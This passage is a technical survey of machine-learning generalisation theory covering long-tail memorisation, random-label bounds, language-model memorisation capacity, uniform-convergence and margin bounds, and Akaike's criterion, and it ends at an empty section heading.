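Suppose that half of all examples come from 50 uncommon subgroups, each making up 1% of the data, and the other half from 5,000 very rare subgroups, each making up 0.01%. Each subgroup has one of ten equally likely labels, which can be learned only from an example of that subgroup. In a training set of 100 examples, about 18 uncommon subgroups and 50 very rare ones will appear exactly once on average. The 18 uncommon ones account for about 18% of future examples, and the 50 very rare ones for only 0.5%. The learner cannot tell which of these 68 subgroups are uncommon,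 so it has to memorise all 68 labels to benefit from the 18. If it guesses these labels instead, its test error rises by about 17 percentage points.

Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation:

$$\text{test error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of single examples not fitted}$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{E[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

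Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The ratio $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once, about 0.28% in the example above. Feldman also considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. With ten balanced classes, a model that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

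The same reasoning can justify fitting some wrong labels. If a subgroup has only one example and its label is more likely right than wrong, fitting that label is the best policy, even though it will sometimes be wrong. If a subgroup has many examples, the learner can detect a wrong label by comparing it with the others, and memorising it can do harm.

Arpit's group took dropout's success as a sign that learning does not need memorisation. Feldman replies that almost all of their regularised networks still fitted the real training data nearly perfectly but reached at most 78% test accuracy, so they must have memorised many real labels. With the two regularisers that held training accuracy to about 97%, networks that fitted random labels less well also had lower test accuracy.

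Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, because retraining a network without each example in turn would take millions of runs. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. They used the same networks to measure how much each training example affects the prediction for each test example.

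On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The researchers found 1,641 pairs on ImageNet and 1,015 on CIFAR-100 in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. Most of the test images in these pairs depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs cut accuracy on the paired test images from 72% to 45%. Overall test accuracy fell by 2.5 points, almost entirely because of those test images.

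This is strong evidence that memorising particular examples helps, but some of the benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. The pairs with the strongest influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports further support from language tasks, but states that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

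### Using random labels to measure generalisation

Because networks fit common patterns first, the extent to which they have fitted random labels can indicate how well they will predict. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, turned this into an upper limit on test error. Their method adds some randomly labelled examples to the training set, trains as usual and measures the error on each part separately. With two classes, the limit is

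$$\text{test error} \le E_{\text{clean}} + 1 - 2E_{\text{random}} + \text{a sampling term}$$

where $E_{\text{clean}}$ and $E_{\text{random}}$ are the training errors on the two parts. The argument has three steps:

1. About half of the random labels are correct by chance, so $E_{\text{random}}$ is the average of the errors on the correct half and the wrong half. The error on the correct half should be close to $E_{\text{clean}}$, so the error on the wrong half is about $2E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{clean}}$.
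2. Training fits the wrong labels it has seen at least as well as it would fit fresh wrong labels. The error on fresh wrong labels is therefore at least $2E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{clean}}$.
3. With two classes, a prediction that disagrees with a wrong label must be correct. The test error is therefore at most 1 minus that amount.

If the error is 2% on the clean examples and 48% on the randomly labelled ones, the bound is 6% before the sampling term. With 50,000 clean and 10,000 random examples, that term adds about 5 percentage points at 90% confidence. If the network fits all the random labels, the bound rises to 100% and becomes vacuous, so the method needs early stopping or a strong enough regulariser.

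The bound also passes the random-label test. If the "clean" labels were random too, the two training errors would be about equal, and the bound would be 1 minus that error. Since the error would not exceed 50%, the bound could not fall below 50%, the error rate of guessing.

Garg and colleagues proved step 2 for training that achieves the fewest possible mistakes, and a similar result for linear models under a stability condition. They had to assume step 2 for deep networks, but the bound held in all their experiments. The table shows their results with ten classes, where the sampling term was 30.7 points.

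| Data and network | Predicted accuracy without the sampling term | Guaranteed accuracy | Actual test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% |

The prediction follows the actual accuracy fairly well, but the formal guarantee is much weaker.

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, used a small amount of label noise to split the generalisation gap into parts. They replaced, for example, 5% of the training labels with random ones, retrained, and scored every prediction against the original labels. The generalisation gap is at most the sum of three quantities, each counted as zero if negative:

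- **Robustness gap:** how much the noise lowers accuracy on the whole training set.
- **Memorisation gap:** how much lower accuracy is on the examples with wrong labels than on the whole noisy training set.
- **Rationality gap:** how much higher accuracy is on the examples with wrong labels than on test examples.

The rationality gap measures how much more likely a network is to answer "dog" for a photograph of a dog after training on it with the label "cat" than if it had never seen the photograph. It would be strange for a wrong label to help, and the gap is usually close to zero. The robustness gap is usually small too, so most of the total comes from memorisation.

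A network that fits every label it receives is wrong on every mislabelled example. With ten classes and 5% noise, its memorisation gap is 95.5 points and its robustness gap is 4.5, which add up to a vacuous limit of 100%. The result is the same whether the original labels were real or random, so the measure fails the random-label test for such networks.

The method works better for training in two stages. A large network first learns to represent images without any labels, for instance by learning which altered pictures come from the same original. A simple classifier then learns the labels from that fixed representation. Bansal and colleagues proved that the memorisation gap is then at most

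$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of labels replaced, $n$ the number of examples and $C$ the complexity of the simple classifier alone. The size of the large network does not matter, because it never sees the labels. With 50,000 images and 5% noise, a limit of 10 points requires $C$ to be about 2.5, far less than the number of bits needed to write down the classifier. The group therefore used a smaller measure of $C$, based on how much the classifier's errors reveal about the label noise. This gave non-vacuous limits for several methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

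### How much language models can memorise

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word. They can reproduce passages from their training text, but a correct continuation may come from general knowledge rather than memory. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by training models on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn.

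Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits and a sequence 704 bits. Since total log loss in bits is a message length, the saving on $N$ sequences measures how much the trained model has memorised:

memorised bits = 704 × N − total log loss in bits

The group trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on datasets of increasing size. The number of memorised bits rose with the amount of data and then levelled off. The group took the highest value as the model's storage capacity, which averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. The random CIFAR-10 labels in the 2016 experiment contain only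 0.1 bits for each parameter of the Inception network.

On real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, they memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. If the estimate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity is about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times that capacity. With that capacity, the model could not have memorised most of its training data, although it may have memorised passages that were repeated often.

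These figures are lower bounds, because better training might store more. Several later estimates are lower:

- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.
- Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit using random binary sequences.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of weights added to an existing language model, and found at least 2 bits per added parameter in one case.

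Differences in training probably explain part of the spread. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, models stored 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and 2 bits after 1,000 times.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, showed them each fact up to 40,000 times and searched extensively for the best training settings. The width needed to memorise every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, their parameter count leaves out the table that stores a list of numbers for each entity, and this table grew with the number of facts. With the table included, the total number of parameters grows at least in proportion to the number of facts, so the result is compatible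 with a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

Practice at memorising noise also makes transformers faster at it. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the random sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest one-layer model learned some new sequences after seeing them once. The group then built a hybrid model, taking the layers that mix information across positions from the end of training and the other layers from before the switch. The hybrid recalled the old sequences better than chance, although the final model had forgotten them. The memories were therefore mostly in the other layers, while the mixing layers had learned a way of representing sequences that also worked for new ones.

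## Bounds that cover every network in a class: capacity, norms and margins

Training error usually underestimates test error. A standard solution in statistical learning theory is to prove that the two are close for every function in the model class at once, so that the result holds for whichever function training selects. Theorists call this guarantee uniform convergence.

### From one function to all of them

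Suppose someone fixes a single function before seeing the data. Its training error is then an ordinary average over $n$ examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that this average differs from the test error by more than $\epsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. In a class of $N$ functions, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $N$ times as large. Setting this probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

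$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and $\delta$ = 5%, the bound limits the gap to 1.0 percentage points. But the number of functions grows very quickly with the number of weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the Inception network that Zhang's group trained on CIFAR-10 has $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ possible settings, and the limit rises to about 1,900 percentage points. The bound is then vacuous, because no gap can exceed 100 points.

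The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $V$ is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Counting labellings is less crude than counting functions, because many functions give the same labels to all the training examples. Bounds based on $V$ have the form $\sqrt{V/n}$, apart from constants and logarithms. For two-class problems, uniform convergence holds for every possible source of data if and only if $V$ is finite, a theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues call the fundamental result of the field. They stress that this is a worst-case guarantee. A class with a very large $V$ can still do well on a particular source of data, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

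A class that can produce every labelling of its $n$ training points has a VC dimension $V$ of at least $n$, so $\sqrt{V/n}$ is at least 1.

### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on a given set of inputs. With two classes, coded as +1 and −1, its empirical version is

$$\hat{R} = E_\sigma \left[ \max_{h} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i) \right]$$

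Each $\sigma_i$ is a random label, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The maximum is the agreement between the labels and the function $h$ that fits them best, and $E_\sigma$ averages this over all draws of the labels. If the best-fitting function for each draw matches a fraction $a$ of the labels on average, then $\hat{R} = 2a - 1$.

A class with only one function has $\hat{R} = 0$, since a function fixed in advance matches half of the random labels on average. Adding its exact opposite raises the value to only about 0.0036 for 50,000 examples. A class that can fit every labelling has $\hat{R} = 1$. The corresponding bound holds for all functions in the class at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

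$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \hat{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The last term is 1.8 percentage points for 50,000 examples and $\delta$ = 5%. With $\hat{R} = 1$, the right-hand side is more than 100% even when the training error is zero.

Zhang and colleagues note that this definition closely resembles their experiment. They used ten classes but expected the same behaviour with two, and concluded that $\hat{R}$ must be close to 1 for their networks. The measure also fails the random-label test because its formula uses the images but not their actual labels.

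### Uniform stability

Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm, not of the model class. An algorithm is uniformly stable at level $\beta$ if replacing one example in any training set never changes the loss on any example by more than $\beta$. The average generalisation gap is then at most $\beta$, because the only difference between a training example and a fresh one is that the algorithm trained on it.

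The difficulty is that β must hold for every possible training set, including sets with random labels. The Inception network's gap on random labels means that $\beta$ for its training procedure must be about 0.9 or more, even when the labels are true. The procedure may well be far more stable on photographs with true labels than on those with random labels, but uniform stability covers only the worst case.

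Zhang's group notes that weaker definitions of stability take the data into account. The weakest is equivalent to a small generalisation gap, and researchers have found it hard to use.

### The noise rate as a lower limit

Noisy labels create a problem for any bound on the gap of an interpolating model. Suppose that even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability $q$, because some labels are unpredictable. A model that interpolates has zero training error and a test error of at least $q$. Therefore

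$$\text{generalisation gap} = \text{test error} - 0 \ge q$$

A valid bound on the gap can never fall below $q$, however much data there is, but it can still be useful when $q$ is small. If 1% of labels are unpredictable, for example, a bound of 5% would be both valid and useful. Sterkenburg's group concludes that such bounds would be vacuous, which doesn't follow for small $q$.

The argument is much stronger when the labels are very noisy. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) considers two-class data in which 80% of the labels are replaced with random ones. Half of the random labels are right by chance, so the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time, while guessing is wrong 50% of the time. A valid bound that improves on guessing must lie between 40% and 50%, so it can be too large by a factor of at most 1.25. Typical bounds contain logarithms and constants that make such precision impossible.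 Their capacity terms would also have to track the amount of label noise, which the usual norms and counts do not measure.

Some methods predict well under these conditions. Kernel machines predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x)$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ can be chosen to fit every label exactly. In experiments Belkin describes, one kernel machine fit every label in data with 80% random labels and still had a test error close to the lowest possible. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) reaches the same view of the existing capacity bounds, but leaves open whether better ones exist.

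CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so the noise argument does not rule out a useful bound for the networks in the 2016 experiment. Belkin accepts that the experiment does not fully rule out data-dependent bounds, because they can be informative for interpolating models when the lowest possible error is small.

### Margins and norms

The random-label test rules out only measures that are the same whether a network is trained on true or random labels. After 2016, theorists therefore turned to bounds that depend on the trained weights and on how confidently the network fits its training examples. The idea dates from the 1990s, when researchers wanted to explain why boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, often did not overfit as more classifiers were added. They proposed that the combined classifier fitted the training data by a wide margin, and that far fewer functions can do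 this than can merely fit the data.

The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. If a picture of a dog gets a score of 7 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and less for every other label, the margin is 3. A negative margin means the network misclassified the example. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any predictions, so the size of a margin means little unless the scale of the network is taken into account. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that a margin bound must correct for scale to be valid.

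*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) makes this correction with the spectral norm of each layer, $\|W_i\|$, which is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input. ReLUs never increase the distance between two inputs, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far the scores can move when an image changes. If the margins are large compared with this product, only a substantial change to an image can alter its predicted label.

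Without constants and logarithms, their bound for a network with $L$ layers is

$$\text{test error} \le \text{share of training examples with margin} \le \gamma \;+\; \frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt{n}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L} \|W_i\|\right) \left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} \left(\frac{\|W_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

Here $B$ is the size of the largest input, and $\|W_i\|_{2,1}$ is a second measure of a layer's weights, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its units' incoming weight vectors. In the general version, weights can be measured by their distance from a reference network chosen in advance. The bound holds simultaneously for every network and every $\gamma$, so one can insert the trained weights and choose $\gamma$ after training.

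The proof reduces infinitely many networks to a finite number:

1. For each layer, draw up a finite list of weight matrices such that every matrix within the norm limits has nearly the same effect on the data as one on the list.
2. Replace each layer of a network with its closest match. This causes a small error, which later layers can magnify by at most the product of their spectral norms.
3. A network with large margins tolerates larger errors, so shorter lists are enough. The number of combinations on the lists then limits the Rademacher complexity.

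Bartlett's group tested the measure on AlexNet, trained without any regularisation and at a constant learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms closely followed the generalisation gap during training and was higher with random labels, whereas the ordinary size of the weights did not follow the gap in this way. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

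The raw margins were similar for true and random labels. After division by the scale term in the bound, the margins were clearly smaller with random labels, so the measure passes the random-label test. The ordering of datasets also seemed plausible. Normalised margins were largest for MNIST with its true labels, and by this measure randomly labelled MNIST was slightly harder than randomly labelled CIFAR-10. The result for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is less convincing. Its margins were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, although a network can learn something from CIFAR-100's labels and nothing from random ones.

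Weight decay had no visible effect on the margins, which is consistent with its small effect on test error in the 2016 experiment. The bound applies to networks with large margins but does not explain why stochastic gradient descent finds such networks.

### The size of the margin bound

The measure separates true from random labels, but the bound itself is enormous. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, computed its main term for VGG-19, a 19-layer network with 92% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images. They squared the term to make it comparable to a parameter count, left out constants, logarithms and some factors for depth, and got about $10^{15}$, far larger than the VC dimension. Dividing by the 50,000 training examples and taking the square root gives a bound of roughly 140,000 on the error rate, which cannot exceed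 1.

The product of norms causes much of this. If each of 19 layers can at most triple the length of its input, the product is $3^{19}$, or about 1.2 billion. Real images are not stretched this much, because they do not point in the direction of greatest stretching at every layer. But improving the proof alone cannot remove the product. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity of a class containing all networks up to a given product of norms is at least proportional to that product.

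In 2017 Behnam Neyshabur and three co-authors derived a similar bound with a shorter proof, based on how much random noise in the weights the network can tolerate. The proof is PAC-Bayesian, meaning it uses a prior distribution over networks. Their bound contains the same product of spectral norms, but its other measure of each layer is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. According to Bartlett's group, this bound is never better than their own.

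### Bounds that grow as the test error falls

A bound that is far too large might still be useful if it rose and fell with the actual generalization gap. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* by training MLPs with five layers and 1,024 units per layer on training sets of 128 to 32,768 MNIST digits. They used one example per step and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

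The table shows how each quantity changed with the number of examples $n$. The last column gives the change that these rates imply between the smallest and largest training sets.

| Quantity | Approximate growth | Change from 128 to 32,768 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | Falls to about 1/11 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | At least $n^{0.4}$ | Rises at least 9-fold |
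| Product of spectral norms | $n$ | Rises 256-fold |
| Bounds of Bartlett's and Neyshabur's groups | At least $n^{0.68}$ | Rise at least 43-fold |

Both bounds have $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator, but the norms in the numerator grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$, so the bounds get worse with more data even though the network improves. By contrast, a simple bound based on the number of parameters shrinks as $n$ grows. Choosing larger values of $\gamma$ did not solve the problem.

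Measuring distances from a better reference point did not help either. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks on two separate data sets from the same starting weights, and the distance between the two sets of trained weights also grew with $n$. The solutions therefore do not cluster more tightly around a common centre as data accumulates.

The effect depends on the training settings, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. This weakens any claim that norm bounds always grow with the data, but a satisfactory explanation of generalisation should also cover the small-batch runs, where test error fell as usual.

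### The flipped-noise construction

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether uniform convergence could give a useful bound if the class were chosen better. They considered the smallest class that the bound must cover, which contains only the classifiers that training returns on typical data sets. They constructed a linear problem in which the bound is nearly vacuous even for this class.

Each input has two parts. The first, $x_1$, is a signal equal to $2yu$, where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The second, $x_2$, contains $D$ random numbers that are unrelated to the label and drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $32/D$. $D$ is much larger than $n$.

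The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes a gradient step of size 1 for each example, which adds $y$ times the input to the weights. After training, the weights are

$$w_1 = 2nu \qquad\qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_2^{(i)}$$

The weights on the signal point in the right direction, while those on the noise are a sum of the random numbers in the training set. To see the consequences, take 1,000 training examples and $D$ = 1,000,000, and multiply the classifier's output by the correct label, so that a positive score means a correct answer:

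- **Fresh example.** The signal contributes $2nu \cdot 2u = 4n\|u\|^2 = 4$. The new noise is unrelated to the old, so it contributes about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. The score is negative for only about 4 examples in 100,000.
- **Training example.** The signal again contributes 4. The example's own noise is part of $w_2$, and multiplying it by itself gives about 32. The score is about 36.
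- **Training example with flipped noise.** Reversing the sign of every number in $x_2$ leaves the signal at 4 but changes the noise contribution to about −32. The score is about −28, so the answer is wrong.

The classifier thus predicts almost perfectly on new data, yet it gets every example wrong in a data set made by flipping the noise in its training set. Such a data set is extremely unlikely to turn up by chance as a test set for this particular classifier. It nevertheless defeats uniform convergence, for the following reasons:

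1. The bell curve is symmetric around zero, so a training set $S$ and its flipped version $S'$ are equally likely to occur.
2. A bound may fail on a small share $\delta$ of unlucky data sets, but this share has to be the same for all classifiers. With $\delta$ = 5%, both $S$ and $S'$ remain among the covered data sets at least 90% of the time.
3. The classifier trained on $S$ is then in the class, and the bound must also cover its error on $S'$. That error is 100%, while its test error is almost zero.
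4. A limit on the absolute difference between the two errors must therefore be close to 100 percentage points.

The argument considers the worst pairing of a classifier in the class with a data set the guarantee covers. The problem would disappear if we could exclude a different unlucky data set for each classifier, but the guarantee would then no longer be uniform.

### Two spheres

A linear model with a million noisy inputs is very different from an ordinary neural network, so Nagarajan and Kolter built a second example in which every input matters. The points lie in 1,000 dimensions. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1, both centred on the origin. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on 4,096 to 65,536 points, again until 99% of the points had a margin of at least 10.

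The test error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To make a matched bad data set, the researchers moved each training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000. Because the original points are spread evenly over both spheres, the moved points have the same distribution as the training set, and the four steps above apply again.

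Pictures of the network's decision boundary show that it bulges near each training point, far enough to include the closest point on the other sphere, so both points get the same label. Near most new points, the boundary runs between the spheres as it should. Random points in 1,000 dimensions rarely land in a bulge, so the bulges have little effect on test error.

From this, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small fluctuations around the training data. The linear result is a theorem, while the result for the spheres rests on measured errors of trained networks. Neither result shows that networks trained on photographs behave the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter also note that uniform convergence might still work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

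### Replies

The classifier does worse on the bad data sets than on fresh data, which is the opposite of overfitting. To guarantee good predictions, it is enough to show that a bad classifier is unlikely to do well on its training data. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this point against the construction in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. They argue that the construction shows that uniform convergence cannot prove that an algorithm predicts badly, which is different from proving that it predicts well.

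Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference in both directions. They reply that existing techniques produce two-sided bounds, which are hard to make purely one-sided. PAC-Bayesian bounds usually look one-sided, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that these are nearly vacuous in their examples too. The objection therefore limits what the theorem rules out in principle, but the bounds that theorists had at the time still fail in these examples.

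*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proves that, in a noisy linear problem, ordinary uniform convergence based on the size of the weights cannot show any learning. The paper then considers only predictors with zero training error on the given data set, and uses this restriction to prove that the error of the one with the smallest weights approaches the lowest possible error as data accumulates.

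The restriction also avoids the flipped-noise argument. On the flipped data set $S'$, the bound has to cover only classifiers that fit $S'$ perfectly. This excludes the classifier trained on $S$, which misclassifies every point in $S'$.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended this method to a broad family of linear regression problems with normally distributed inputs. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) studied networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and found that the standard bound can become vacuous for these networks while the bound for interpolating predictors remains informative. These results show that uniform convergence can explain good predictions from models that fit noise, but they do not yet cover deep networks in which training changes every layer.

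Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided version but apply it to a substitute for the trained model. They call the substitute a surrogate, and choose it to resemble the trained model without fitting the data so closely. If $h$ is the trained model and $Q$ the surrogate, the gap splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{gap}(h) = \big[\text{test}(h) - \text{test}(Q)\big] + \big[\text{test}(Q) - \text{train}(Q)\big] + \big[\text{train}(Q) - \text{train}(h)\big]$$

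Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle part, the surrogate's own gap. Other arguments must cover the differences between the model and its surrogate. For linear regression with noisy labels, the surrogate is the model that the same method would have produced from noise-free labels. Negrea's group proved that, under certain conditions on the inputs, all possible surrogates have small gaps. They also proved that no two-sided uniform bound could work for the original models.

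Their other example closely follows the logic of the flipped data sets. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits, and a classifier trained on 10,000 strings is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training strings. Its test error is negligible because there are $2^{100}$ possible strings. The surrogate discards the first 30 bits of each training string and averages over the classifiers that would result from redrawing those bits at random. It has the same average test error as the original, but it is almost never wrong on the opposites because it no longer depends on exactly which strings they are. For these numbers, the theorem limits the average gap to about 0.013 percentage points.

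This answers an objection Nagarajan and Kolter had already raised, that a bound for a modified classifier would not explain the performance of the original, because the formula explicitly accounts for the difference between the two. But the formula is useful only with a suitable surrogate. If the surrogate discards all information about the training data, its own gap is zero on average, and the third part equals the gap the formula was meant to explain. Negrea's group knew how the data were generated in both of their examples, which made a good surrogate much easier to find than it would be for a network trained on photographs.

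In 2026 the blogger LawrenceC partly retracted the pessimism of an earlier essay, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. The new essay gives more credit to theories of very wide networks, especially Tensor Programs, which led to a method for choosing training settings on a small network and reusing them on a wider one. The retraction does not cover the bounds discussed here. LawrenceC still calls the results of Zhang's group and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for the older uniform-convergence and PAC-Bayesian approaches, and finds nothing in the theory of wide networks that resolves the puzzles those results raised.

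## Akaike's criterion and the counting of parameters

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike published his criterion in the early 1970s. It estimates the average gap between training and test loss for the weights that best fit the training data, whereas a uniform bound has to hold for the worst network in a class. The gap is measured in log loss rather than error rate. For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, the estimate is $p/n$ nats per example, or one nat per parameter over the whole training set.

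### Deriving the penalty

Let $L(w)$ be the expected log loss of the weights $w$ on a fresh example and $L_n(w)$ their average loss on the training set. The weights $w^*$ minimise $L$, and the fitted weights $\hat w$ minimise $L_n$. The aim is to find the average of $L(\hat w) - L_n(\hat w)$ over possible training sets.

1. The weights $w^*$ do not depend on the training set, so on average $L_n(w^*) = L(w^*)$.
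2. Near its minimum, $L$ has the shape of a bowl. Moving from $w^*$ to $\hat w$ raises the loss on fresh data by about $\frac12 (\hat w - w^*)^\top H (\hat w - w^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$.
3. The training loss is a bowl with its minimum at $\hat w$. If $n$ is large, its curvature is nearly the same, so $L_n(\hat w)$ lies below $L_n(w^*)$ by about the same amount.
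4. The expected gap is the sum of these two amounts, or the average of $(\hat w - w^*)^\top H (\hat w - w^*)$.
5. The fitted weights miss $w^*$ because the gradient of the training loss at $w^*$ is not exactly zero. It is an average of $n$ independent gradients with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$. The miss is about $-H^{-1}$ times this average, so its covariance is $H^{-1} C H^{-1}/n$.

Putting step 5 into step 4 gives

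$$\text{expected gap} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\text{tr}(H^{-1}C)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

The last step needs the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights:

$$F(w) = E\big[\nabla_w \ell(w)\, \nabla_w \ell(w)^\top\big], \quad \text{with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities}$$

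If a direction in weight space has high Fisher information, the data determine the weights precisely in that direction. If it has none, moving the weights that way changes no prediction. When the true rule belongs to the model class, $H$ and $C$ both equal $F$ at $w^*$. Then $H^{-1}C$ is the identity matrix, its trace is $p$, and the criterion is

$$\text{AIC} = L_n(\hat w) + \frac{p}{n}$$

Statistical software usually reports $2n$ times this number, which does not affect the ranking.

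The result is exact for a model with one weight that uses the sample average to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. Up to an additive constant, the expected loss is $\frac12 + \frac{1}{2n}$ on fresh data and $\frac12 - \frac{1}{2n}$ on the training data, so the gap is $1/n$.

### Takeuchi's penalty and the network information criterion

If the true variance in this example is 4 but the model assumes 1, the gap becomes $4/n$. The curvature $H$ is still 1, but the gradients vary more, so $C$ is 4. The trace formula gives the correct gap, while counting parameters still gives $1/n$. Kei Takeuchi proposed the trace in 1976 as a general penalty for models that need not contain the true rule.

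Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, derived the same penalty for neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Their version allows other loss functions and explicit regularisers such as weight decay. They wanted to use it to choose the number of hidden units in a network.

They also stressed that the models have to be nested, a restriction that users of Akaike's criterion often overlook. Step 1 holds only on average. For a single training set, random variation shifts the total loss by an amount proportional to $\sqrt n$. With 50,000 examples and a standard deviation of one nat per example, that is about 224 nats, as much as the penalty for 224 parameters. Nested models have this shift in common, so it cancels when they are compared. The Inception network and the MLPs of the 2016 experiment are not nested, so the cancellation argument does not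 cover them.

### The score of the Inception network

Guessing evenly among the ten CIFAR-10 classes takes no parameters and gives a total training loss of

$$50{,}000 \times \ln 10 \approx 115{,}129 \text{ nats}$$

Because log loss cannot fall below zero, a network with more than 115,129 parameters scores worse than guessing even if it gives every training label a probability of 1. In an MLP with one hidden layer, each hidden unit adds 2,363 parameters on the cropped images, so Akaike's criterion rules out any such network with more than 48 hidden units.

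The small Inception network classifies 85.75% of the test images correctly, but its Akaike penalty is 1,649,402 nats, 14 times the total loss from guessing. The Bayesian information criterion penalizes each parameter more heavily and gives the network an even worse score. Akaike's penalty implies a test loss of about 33 nats per image. An accurate network can have a high log loss if it is very confident in its mistakes, but that cannot account for a loss this high. Only 14.25% of the images are misclassified, so the average loss on them would have to exceed 200 nats, which corresponds to a probability below $10^{-86}$ for the correct label.

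### Too few examples for the parameters

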